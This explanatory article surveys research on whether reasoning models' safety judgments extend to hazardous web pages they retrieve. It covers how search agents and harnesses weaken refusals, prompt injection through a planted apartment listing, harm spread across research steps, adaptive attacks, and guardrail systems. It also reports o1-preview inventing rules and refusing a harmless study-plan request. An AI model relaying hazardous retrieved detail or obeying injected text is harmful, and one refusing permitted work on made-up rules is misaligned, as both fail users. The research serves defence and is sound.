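# Reasoning models deliberating over the safety of retrieved material before answering

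## How a reasoning model searches, and where safety judgments can enter

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Some developers also train these models to recall a written safety policy in their reasoning, compare the request with it, and decide how to reply. Many of the same models can search the web, which brings in text that was not in the conversation when the model first considered the request. Some of that text may be dangerous to pass on. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether the model's safety reasoning extends to retrieved text, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. Most of the experiments use requests that the policy forbids, and few test harmless requests that lead the model to a dangerous page.

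### The parts of the system

The text that a reasoning model writes before and between its actions is its chain of thought. Users first prompted ordinary models to write this way by showing them worked examples or telling them to think step by step. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do it without being told. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) express this as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$, where the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a prompt $x$ and a context $C$ and produces a thought $T$ and an answer $A$. They add that reasoning models hardly differ in structure from earlier chat models, so the difference lies in the training. Much of that training rewards outcomes that a simple program can verify, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. These rewards don't measure safety, so developers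 have to add it by other means.

A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, the model writes a message addressed to the tool, the tool's output comes back as a new message in the conversation, and the model runs again until it writes a message that ends its turn. The chain of thought may be hidden from the user or shown only in summary, partly because the model may consider answers there that the policy forbids. A dangerous detail copied into hidden reasoning has therefore not yet reached the user. Relaying, which means passing such material from a source to the user by quoting, summarising or combining it, happens in the answer.

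Retrieval-augmented generation is the older and simpler way of giving a model outside text. Software looks up documents that match the user's request and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In the basic version, the software does this once, and the model does not control the lookup. A search agent, by contrast, writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again.

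Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually do it with example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which human raters or another model score the answers. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, point out that researchers designed these methods for models that answer without external information, and several groups have since found that models give more harmful answers once they can search. Ordinary refusal training conveys the safety policy, the written rules behind the refusals, only through examples. Deliberative alignment, a newer method, trains the model to recall the policy itself and reason over it before answering.

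### The search loop

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, give a compact notation for what a search agent does. At step $t$ the model receives the context

$$C_t = (I_{\text{agent}},\; x,\; r_{<t},\; q_{<t},\; \mathcal{D}_{<t})$$

Here $I_{\text{agent}}$ denotes the instructions that tell the model how to act as an agent, $x$ is the user's request, and the other terms contain all the reasoning, queries and retrieved passages from earlier steps. At step $t$, the model writes either more reasoning $r_t$ and a query $q_t$, or the final answer $o$. If it writes a query, the retriever $\mathcal{R}$ returns passages $\mathcal{D}_t = \mathcal{R}(q_t)$, the software appends them to the context, and step $t+1$ begins. An agent that produces $T_x$ outputs has therefore searched $T_x - 1$ times, and one that answers without searching has $T_x = 1$. The full record of the task,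 $y = ((r_t, q_t, \mathcal{D}_t)_{t=1}^{T_x-1}, o)$, is its trajectory.

For example, suppose a user asks for a history of a past poisoning case and, for simplicity, that each query returns one page. The model reasons that this is a question about criminal history ($r_1$) and searches for the case by name ($q_1$), which returns a short summary ($\mathcal{D}_1$). A second query returns a newspaper account of the trial. A third, about the investigation, returns a page that sets out the evidence and includes details of how the poisoner prepared the substance. Dangerous material therefore first appears in $C_4$, before the model starts writing its answer.

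The model writes $q_t$ before it receives the passages $\mathcal{D}_t$, so they are not part of $C_t$, and the first reasoning that can take account of them is $r_{t+1}$. After the last search, the notation has only the output $o$, with no symbol for reasoning between the last page and the answer. Reasoning models can still write such reasoning, and it is their only chance to deal with the last page, the one that matters in the poisoning example, before the answer begins.

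### Four places for a judgment

A safety judgment can apply to the request $x$, each query $q_t$, each result $\mathcal{D}_t$, or the answer $o$.

The judgment on the request comes first, in $r_1$, when the context holds only the instructions and the user's words. If the model refuses here, it never searches. The judgment on a query comes whenever the model is about to search. It can catch what the first judgment missed, since a vague request may lead the model to write a query that plainly seeks forbidden material. Zhan and colleagues build this judgment into training by having a second model label each query safe or unsafe and rewarding or penalizing the agent accordingly.

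Safe queries can still return unsafe results. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kidnap someone. The agent searches for recent kidnapping cases, perhaps to explain the legal consequences, and finds reports that describe the criminals' methods. It may then abandon its original intention and follow its sources. Zhan and colleagues propose this as an explanation of their results, not as a measured trajectory, but it is plausible, and it is a reason to judge the results as well as the query. The model, or a filter in front of it, can discard a page or mark part of it as unfit to pass on. The last of the four judgments is on the answer, and it is the only one based on the text the user will read.

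A model can do well on one of these judgments and badly on another. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a later study from the same team as *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, measured two of them separately. It gave models harmful requests together with the address of a page that directly assists the harmful behaviour, then recorded how often each model fetched the page and how often its answer was harmful after fetching. With requests in English, Claude Sonnet 4 fetched the page 49.2% of the time and gave a harmful answer in 21.4% of those cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched it less often, 39.5% of the time, but gave a harmful answer in 73.5% of those cases. Comparing only how often the models fetched the page would therefore wrongly rank Gemini 2.5 Flash as the safer of the two.

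Engineers can also place the safety judgments outside the model. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou et al., 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, a system for agents that write long research reports. It has separate guards for the input, the research plan, the retrieved references and the finished report. This is nearly the same division, except that the second guard examines a plan rather than individual queries. The input, plan and output guards grade severity from 1 to 3. They rewrite the text at 1 or 2 and stop the process at 3, though the plan guard may ask for a new plan instead. The reference guard checks whether the address or the content is malicious, and scores the source for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. A reference that fails the check gets the lowest score and a warning tag but still goes to the component that writes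 the report, so much still depends on how that component uses it.

The guards in that system are separate calls to a model, but a reasoning model could in principle make all four judgments in its own chain of thought. A safety check is a passage of reasoning that judges whether the next action or answer is acceptable, and a re-check is a safety check that the model makes after new material has arrived. Re-checks happen between the query and the final output. Nawal and colleagues observe in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that most defences so far sit at those two visible ends, and that researchers understand the steps in between less well.

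### Hazardous material is not prompt injection

Much of the published work on unsafe web pages concerns a different problem, prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines this as a kind of social engineering in which a third party hides instructions in content that the model will read. The danger is that the model will follow those instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and an attacker has put text in a listing that tricks the model into recommending that listing regardless of what the user wanted.

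Hazardous material is content whose detail could help someone cause serious harm, regardless of who wrote it or why. The danger is that the model will relay it, which can happen without an attacker. In the poisoning example, the page with the preparation details might come from a historian or a court archive, and its author probably never thought about language models.

A defence against one problem need not help with the other. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the chain of command as the core of the Model Spec. The chain of command ranks the sources of instructions. Tool output has no authority by default, and the model must treat any instruction inside it as information. This rule deals with the apartment listing but not the poison recipe, which is already information and whose instructions are meant for a human reader. A model that followed the rule perfectly could still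 copy the recipe into its answer. Another model might hold back every dangerous detail and still follow a page's instruction to click a link. A single page can contain both problems, but the subject here is hazardous material.

### Four combinations of request and page

Since the request and the pages can each be harmful or harmless, there are several situations to keep apart.

| Request | Retrieved pages | Where the danger first shows |
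|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | In the request |
| Harmful | Hazardous | In the request |
| Harmless | One page is hazardous | In that page |
| Harmless | Hazardous only in combination | In the accumulated context |

A model that retrieves only harmless pages can still give a harmful answer to a harmful request, because it can draw on what it already knows. Nawal and colleagues, who included pages that argue against the harmful behaviour, conclude that the harmful content in their models' answers came from the models and not from the pages. Zhan and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the unsafe documents from the search results of a 7-billion-parameter search agent that they had trained only to answer questions well. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the agent's rate of harmful answers fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%. Judging the search results is not enough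 for such requests, and the obvious remedy is for the model to judge the request soundly as well.

When the request is harmful and the pages are hazardous too, the risk is greater because the pages may supply detail that the model lacks. The remedy is still for the model to recognise that the request is harmful and refuse before it searches.

This remedy doesn't work when the request is harmless, because a judgment on the request depends only on $C_1 = (I_{\text{agent}}, x)$. Two users might send the same words about the same poisoning case, but one user's third search returns a harmless archive page and the other's returns the page with the preparation details. At step 1 the two contexts are identical, so the model has no grounds for treating the users differently. Refusing both would deny them an ordinary piece of history, but if the model allows both, any protection against the dangerous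 page has to come later.

The model can anticipate some dangers. A search for the history of a poisoning could turn up preparation details, for example, and the model might decide in $r_1$ to leave out any that appear. This is sensible and may well help, but the model must still make a later judgment, because it has to recognise the details when they arrive and apply its decision to them. Planning ahead also works only where the danger is foreseeable, and a search on an innocent subject can lead to a page that nobody would have predicted.

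Danger is harder still to detect when it is spread across pages. Suppose three pages each held a fragment of the method, useless alone but dangerous together. A filter that examines the pages one at a time will pass all three, correctly by its own standard, because the danger exists only in the accumulated context $C_4$ or in an answer that joins the fragments. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reports a related effect for harmful requests, in which research in many steps spreads the harm across them and does not trigger the model's refusal mechanisms. A re-check for this case has to assess what the new page adds to the earlier ones, rather than whether it is dangerous alone.

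What the model should do in the poisoning example is clearer, at least under OpenAI's rules as of October 2025. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision in August 2026.) The *Model Spec* forbids detailed, actionable steps for harming people, with no exception for historical questions. It lets a model translate or summarise restricted text that the user has pasted into the conversation, because the user already has it. This permission does not cover text the model fetches from a link or a title. A plausible reason is that the user may never have found the page, or may not have known which part of it mattered.

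So the model should write the history, covering the people, the investigation and the trial, but leave out the preparation details. It can go wrong by relaying those details or by refusing the whole task after seeing the third page. The second error is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the policy allows.

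## What retrieval does to refusals that hold without it

To find out whether safety reasoning protects a search agent, a developer first needs to know how models behave without it. Several groups have given the same models the same harmful requests with and without retrieved material. The models usually refuse less often with it, even when it is harmless, though some barely change and irrelevant pages can make models safer. Most of the models in these studies do not reason before they answer.

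### Harmful questions with ordinary search results

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. They used the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation. For each question, they retrieved five paragraphs from English Wikipedia by keyword search and instructed the model to answer using only those paragraphs. For comparison, each model also answered without documents. Llama Guard 2 then classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

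Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when they had the documents. Llama-3-8B, which had refused almost everything without them, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%, and those answers appeared in all 16 of the study's risk categories, up from 7. The results were nearly the same when the prompt also let the models use their own knowledge.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous detail, so An and colleagues checked whether the documents themselves supplied the harmful answers. They had two models look for such answers in each set of five documents, then corrected the flagged sets by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets contained any. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

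| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, an unsafe set was about four times as risky as a safe one. But safe sets were so much more common that they accounted for most of the unsafe answers:

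$$P(\text{safe documents} \mid \text{unsafe answer}) = \frac{0.947 \times 0.079}{0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315} \approx 0.82$$

Replacing every unsafe set with a safe one would therefore have lowered this model's rate only from 9.2% to about 8%.

In a sample of these cases that the researchers read, the models sometimes put innocent information to a harmful use. For example, a passage about police who track fleeing cars by GPS became advice for people trying to escape. In other cases, the models added harmful detail from their training, despite instructions in the prompt to use only the documents.

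Gemma-7B has a low rate of unsafe answers in the table because it was bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents held nothing relevant. A model that misses harmless answers will also miss harmful ones, so poor reading can produce a low rate of unsafe answers.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built search agents on GPT-4o-mini and four small open models, gave them access to Wikipedia or the open web, and compared them with the same models without search. They also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, whose makers had removed internal features that produce refusals. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful web tasks, Llama 3.2-3B refused 82% of the time without search, 61% to 65% as an agent, and 58% in its uncensored version. Mistral-7B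 refused 86% of the time without search, 47% to 57% as an agent, and 46% in its uncensored version.

Search lowered these two models' refusal rates most of the way to those of their uncensored versions. That is less alarming than it sounds, because removing the features did not always remove the refusals. The uncensored Llama still refused 79% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another of the test sets. The uncensored Qwen2.5-3B did lose nearly all its refusals, refusing only 10% on SafeArena, but the model's agents still refused 62% to 72%.

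Yu and colleagues then added a safety prompt instructing the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before each query and to check each answer for ethical problems and errors. They describe the benefit as limited. Averaged over the five models and three kinds of agent, refusals on XSTest fell from 97% without search to 80% with it, and the prompt raised them to 86%. On SafeArena the corresponding figures were 84%, 61% and 73%. The prompt recovered about a third of the lost refusals on XSTest and about half on SafeArena. The effect varied widely between agents. Some Llama and Gemma agents refused almost as often as they had without search, but on XSTest the Wikipedia agent built on GPT-4o-mini refused less often with the prompt (76%) than without it (85%).

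The same team gave 250 harmless prompts to Llama 3.2-3B and to its web agent, and found no significant difference in how safe the answers were. This is mildly reassuring, but the team had not chosen the prompts to lead to dangerous pages, so the result is weak evidence about requests like the poisoning history.

### Separating the page from the fetch

An agent adds a tool, new instructions and new text to a plain model all at once. Nawal and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied how it reached the model. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects, and stored copies of the pages so that every model read the same text. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance. The table gives averages over eight open models.

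| Condition | What the model receives, in order | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | Harmful request | 1.80 |
| Page pasted in | Page, then harmful request, in one message | 2.47 |
| Page fetched on the harmful request | Harmful request, then the page it fetches | 2.66 |
| Page fetched in an earlier turn | Harmless instruction to fetch, page, then harmful request | 2.44 |

Putting the page in the prompt, with no tool involved, accounts for 0.67 of the total rise of 0.86. Fetching the page in response to the harmful request adds the other 0.19. Moving the fetch to an earlier turn reduces the rise by 0.22. The harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils (here, with an answer scoring 3 or more), was 28.7% with no page and 47.1% when the model fetched the page on the harmful request.

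The researchers attribute the effect of timing to what they call commitment bias, in which a model that has already acted on a request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse it. Further tests counted against some other explanations. The earlier turn might help by giving the model a second chance to refuse, so the researchers put a harmless greeting before the usual request and fetch. In six models, this lowered harmfulness by 0.10, compared with 0.29 for moving the fetch. The format of tool output might also matter, so they wrapped the pasted page in the tags used for tool output. Fetching was still more harmful than pasting in eight of nine models.

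These tests don't rule out that the models may refuse less because the request is further from the answer, whether or not they have committed themselves to anything. When the model fetches on the harmful request, a long page separates the request from the answer, whereas in the two milder conditions the request comes immediately before the answer. An ordinary search agent is in the worse position under either explanation, because its pages always arrive after the request. Re-checking the request after reading the page looks like a sensible remedy in both cases.

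The instructions in this experiment also told the model to start by fetching. To see what models do when they have a choice, the researchers gave eleven of them harmful requests with no address and made the fetching tool optional. Qwen2.5-3B used the tool for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%.

### Pages that warn and pages on other subjects

Even with pages that argue against a harmful act, mean harmfulness was 2.25, compared with 1.80 with no page. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one after it fetched a fire-safety page on how to respond to such threats. It added a note that bomb threats are illegal.

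Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. The effect is real for some models, but the average probably overstates it. Their confidence intervals exclude zero for only five of the eight models. For all four Qwen models, the gap between the two published means is larger than the interval's upper bound, perhaps because some requests had no warning page. The content of a page also matters, since harmfulness was higher, at 2.91, with pages that supplied what the request asked for.

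Pages on unrelated subjects had no such effect. When the researchers replaced each page with one unrelated to the request, mean harmfulness fell to 1.72, slightly below the level with no page. Several of the unrelated pages were themselves hazardous, covering cash-machine malware, the synthesis of an illegal drug, or a software exploit. Even these didn't make the models more willing to answer, the way warnings about the requested subject often did.

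### Pages that contain the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) distinguished more sharply between a page that contains the answer and one that is only on the same subject. They had Claude write each harmful question from a Wikipedia article that answered it at least in part. Five open models responded to 346 of these questions in four conditions: with no documents, with the article that held the answer, with related articles that did not, and with random harmless articles. A separate model checked the related articles and rejected any that gave even part of the answer. Three safety classifiers voted on each response.

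Every model gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when they were random articles. With related articles, the rate of harmful responses stayed near or below the no-document level for Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, rose slightly for Phi-4-14B, and rose clearly for Qwen2.5-7B.

They also measured how often a response gave the specific dangerous content the question asked for. Averaged over the five models, this happened in 17% of responses with no documents, 66% with the answer supplied, 12% with related articles and 2% with random ones. These figures measure accuracy, and the classifiers judged some accurate responses harmless, but the same conditions rank highest and lowest by both measures.

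The low figure for random articles is partly due to the instructions. The models were instructed to use only the documents, and many refused because the documents had no relevant information. A model that refuses for this reason is not responding to the danger, and it may well answer once a search finds the right page.

### Why the studies disagree

Nawal and colleagues found that related pages raise harm even when they oppose the act, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found this clearly in only one model of five. But the two studies largely agree on the three models they share. In the first study, warning pages moved the harm score from 1.97 to 2.90 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 2.02 to 1.97 for Gemma-3-12B, and from 1.76 to 1.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, where the rise was within the margin of error. In the second, related articles also made Qwen2.5-7B clearly worse and left the other two roughly unchanged.

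Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of models. Four of the eight open models in the first study are Qwen models. Warning pages raised the harmfulness of those four by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

The two studies also use different requests. *RAG-Safety-Bench* contains questions with factual answers but no requests to write harmful text. The other study does include requests for harmful text, including threats and disinformation. A retrieved page doesn't have to contain the answer to these requests, because the model can use material from any page on the subject. The scoring may add to the difference in results, since a five-point scale registers a partial lapse that a vote between safe and unsafe can miss.

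The instruction to use only the documents probably explains some of the good results with related articles, but not all of them. An and colleagues gave nearly the same instruction and still found more unsafe answers with safe documents. They checked the documents for harmful answers, so useful fragments may have passed, whereas the audit in *RAG-Safety-Bench* also excluded partial answers.

Yu and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion than the others, that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. They found that a single document was enough to lower refusals, and that more documents or a more accurate search changed little. However, they measured search accuracy on a separate fact-checking dataset and never deliberately gave the agent irrelevant pages. Both studies that did found that harm stayed at or below its level with no page, which counts against the strong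 form of the conclusion. A smaller conflict is that the models An and colleagues tested tended to become less safe as the number of documents grew.

### What makes the models answer

The simplest explanation is that the retrieved page supplies the answer. This fits the large rise in *RAG-Safety-Bench* and the fourfold difference between safe and unsafe documents for Llama-3-8B. It can't explain why warnings raise harm, or why most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents.

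Those cases suggest that a page on the right subject leads the model to use knowledge it already has. Nawal and colleagues tested this on two Qwen models. Where a warning page had made the answer more harmful, the pages scored about 2 for harmfulness and the answers scored more than 4, so the extra harm must have come from something other than the pages. The answers also shared more vocabulary with what the same model wrote when the researchers disabled its refusals and gave it no page. The vocabulary comparison used only 25 cases across the two models.

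The researchers also measured the probability that the answer would open with a refusal. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 92% with no page and 30% with a warning page. When GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms in the page with neutral words but kept the warnings, the probability rose to 81%. It was 79% with an unrelated page fetched in the same way. The researchers had picked requests on which the warning page was known to raise harm, so the size of the drop is not typical. But the difference between the two versions of the page still suggests that the subject matter caused the drop.

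In six models, fetched pages raised mean harmfulness by 0.92, and 400-word factual summaries of those pages still raised it by 0.58. A summary keeps the subject but drops most of the text, so this result is also consistent with the subject mattering more than the length.

Commitment to answering after a fetch explains less of the rise. Timing accounts for about a quarter of it in the eight open models, and the gap shrinks from 0.22 to 0.12 when the page is off-topic. In the unrelated-page test, Qwen2.5-14B still usually refused after making a real fetch. If fetching does commit a model to answering, it does so mainly when the page is relevant.

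These explanations are compatible, and the importance of each probably varies by model. The supply of information seems to matter most for Gemma-3-12B, which showed no paradox with warnings but answered far more questions when the documents contained the answer. For the smaller Qwen models, the documents' subject alone has a considerable effect.

### A filter that sees the request and the page

If the danger comes from combining the request and the page, a filter that reads both might catch it. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, 577 pairs of a harmful request and a page. About half the pages opposed the harmful act, and half supplied what the request asked for. They then kept the pages but replaced every request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page and list its main points.

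| Request | Stopped on the request alone | Stopped on the page alone | Stopped on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| Neutral instruction, same pages | 0.0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Harmless trivia question with its own page | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The filter relied mostly on the request. It stopped harmful requests less often when the page was added, and it stopped pages less often when they came with a neutral instruction than when it saw them alone.

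This is the closest any of these studies comes to pairing a harmless request with a hazardous page. Many of the pages are warnings that a model may summarise freely, so the figure of 35.0% doesn't mean that the filter missed the other 65%. The filter stopped 42.2% of the pages that supplied what the harmful request had asked for. Some of the pages in this group are copyrighted texts, and summarising them would do little harm. Still, the filter had judged 53.7% of the same group unsafe when it saw the pages alone, so the harmless wording made it more lenient towards identical text. A re-check in a chain of thought could fail in the same way if the model took an innocent request as evidence that the page is safe to relay.

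A filter on the finished answer did better with harmful requests. For the models that fetched a page, it cut the harmful-compliance rate from 46.4% to 5.1%, though with a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%.

### Newer models in complete agents

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) reports tests of four recent GPT models inside five scientific agents. Each agent is a harness, the prompts and software that connect a model to databases and other tools. The researchers made each of 50 harmful chemistry requests three times and counted a request as fulfilled if any response was harmful. The table shows the results for plain requests, which make no attempt to trick the model.

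| Model | Alone | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

A single request changes the result by 2 points, so the small changes mean little. The large ones show that a harness can undo a recent model's refusals. The effect depends heavily on the pairing of harness and model, since STELLA changed almost nothing and DrugAgent made three of the four models much worse.

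GPT-6-Luna held up on plain requests under every harness. But under an adaptive attack, which rewords the request based on the model's earlier responses, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% in the agents. Its good results on plain requests did not come mainly from refusing, since it explicitly refused only 46% of them alone and 9% in DrugAgent. Some of the remaining responses may have been harmless only because the chemistry was wrong or incomplete. Lee and colleagues warn that such errors are unlikely to keep protecting against harm as models improve.

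Retrieval does not account for all of this. When Lee and colleagues switched off the tools in Biomni and repeated the adaptive attack on GPT-5.5, the share of requests fulfilled went from 56% to 60%. Switching off the external tools in STELLA moved it from 54% to 52%. Without a harness, GPT-5.5 had fulfilled 2% of the requests under this attack. The harness can evidently weaken refusals with little or no outside text, perhaps through its instructions or its repeated calls to the model. Yu and colleagues had similarly suspected that instructions to retrieve and answer shift the model's attention from judging the request to completing the task. Lee and colleagues treat their comparison as exploratory, because removing a tool can disrupt the rest of the harness.

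### Which of the models reason

None of the eleven models in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* is a reasoning model. The same is true of the five models Yu and colleagues used to build their search agents, the five in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the eight open models whose results Nawal and colleagues averaged. Lee and colleagues tested the recent GPT models, which can reason, but do not report how much reasoning they allowed.

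The remaining models are the commercial ones, which Nawal and colleagues tested only with warning pages. The table shows how much a warning page raised harmfulness compared with no page, excluding copyright requests. It also shows how much higher harmfulness was when the model fetched the page in the same turn as the harmful request rather than in an earlier turn.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Effect of a warning page | Effect of timing |
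|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Yes | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4 | No | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +0.07 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional | not tested | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Optional | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | +0.22 | −0.37 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the exception on timing, giving harmful answers to 32.7% of requests when it had fetched the page earlier and 23.1% when it fetched the page on the harmful request. The researchers offer no explanation for the difference. Moving the fetch to an earlier turn is therefore not a dependable defence for every model.

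o4-mini is the only model in the table that certainly reasoned, and its results hardly changed with retrieval. Reasoning may not be the cause, since GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not reason and their results changed about as little with warning pages. All three models refused nearly everything without retrieval, so good refusal training of any kind might produce the same result. The test was also mild, because it left out the pages that contain the answer, which raised harm the most in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. None of the five studies ran the same model with its reasoning on and off, which would separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of the training.

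## Teaching a model to reason over a written safety policy

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 to teach its o-series models, which later included o4-mini, to reason over a written safety policy. Other groups have since adapted it to smaller open models. Nearly all the published tests use harmful requests and no search tool, so they measure how well a model judges the request and give only indirect evidence about how it would judge a retrieved page.

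### The training pipeline

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company's announcement of the method, begins with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI also has a collection of prompts sorted by safety category, such as self-harm. The training then goes as follows:

1. Software puts the part of the policy that covers the prompt's category into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message.
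2. The helpful-only model writes a chain of thought and an answer. Since the policy is in view, the reasoning refers to it.
3. A judge, which is another model with access to the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the system prompts. Each remaining example consists of a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer.
5. OpenAI fine-tunes the helpful-only model on these examples, so it learns to produce the reasoning as well as the answer.
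6. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model responds to more prompts and the same judge supplies a reward.

Nobody writes the reasoning or the answers by hand. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argue that this will matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to write or label such examples.

In the last stage, the judge receives the prompt and the answer but not the chain of thought, according to *Deliberative alignment*, BlueDot Impact's explainer of the method. If the judge also rewarded the reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well but reflects little of how it reached the answer.

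### What deleting the policy does

Let $x$ be the prompt, $k$ its safety category and $\pi_k$ the policy text for that category. In step 2, the model $G$ writes its reasoning $r$ and answer $o$ with the policy in front of it:

$$(r, o) \sim G(\cdot \mid \pi_k, x)$$

In step 5, the model has weights $\theta$, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the same text without the policy:

$$\log p_\theta(r, o \mid x) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) + \sum_j \log p_\theta(o_j \mid x, r, o_{<j})$$

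Here $r_i$ and $o_j$ are single tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Suppose part of the reasoning quotes a rule against helping people break the law. The model can't copy the rule from the prompt, because it has been removed, leaving only the request and the model's own reasoning so far. Fine-tuning can therefore make the quotation likely only by storing the rule in the weights and linking it to requests like $x$. Researchers call this context distillation.

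The model therefore learns to recall a rule in response to a cue, and the cue in these examples is the prompt.

A developer could instead leave the policy in the prompt permanently. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, give two reasons against this: a comprehensive policy makes the context long, which slows the model down, and the model may overlook the rule it needs.

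A model that recalls its safety policy from memory can invent rules that don't exist. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) describes running a monitor over 102,443 responses that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, gave to synthetic prompts. In 91 of them, about 0.09%, the monitor found that the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, a user wanted a study plan for a university application, and the model refused because it reasoned that writing one would amount to academic cheating.

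Earlier methods use the written policy only to label training data. People score the answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while in Anthropic's Constitutional AI a model scores them using written principles. OpenAI argues that both methods train the model on the labels but not on the policy itself, so it can easily misjudge which requests to refuse. For instance, it might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process because many of the requests it learned to refuse contained the word "kill".

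Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the new method as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought. That is a fair summary of the components, but the model now also learns to write text that includes the policy.

Giving a model a fuller statement of the safety rules may not always improve its reasoning. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares extensive written safety codes with simple codes paired with example cases. Models that referred to the extensive codes were consistently less helpful, but only sometimes less harmful. Training on simple codes with cases produced safer behaviour that carried over better to new situations. This result still supports having the model reason before it answers.

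### The results for o1

OpenAI credits deliberative alignment for o1's ability to reason about its policies. The o1 system card compares the model with GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. The table shows how often each model responded safely to harmful requests and complied with harmless ones.

| Test | Desired response | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | Safe | 99% | 100% |
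| Challenging harmful requests | Safe | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat | Safe | 94.5% | 98% |
| Standard harmless requests | Complies | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless requests from XSTest | Complies | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images | Safe | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images | Complies | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was safer and also refused fewer harmless requests. This combination is the main reason to take the method seriously, because a model can always become safer by refusing more. On images, o1 was slightly less safe but complied with twice as many harmless requests.

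The comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, which leave out parts of the training to see what each contributes. They concluded that the fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting point for reasoning about safety and that the reinforcement learning refines this reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that the training generalizes well to situations outside the training data. It illustrates the model's reasoning with a request written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. The user wanted an untraceable way to take payments for an adult website and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, the model decoded the request, noticed that the user wanted to avoid the police, and considered the policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It then refused.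 The model found a danger that the cipher had hidden, though one example can't show how often this happens.

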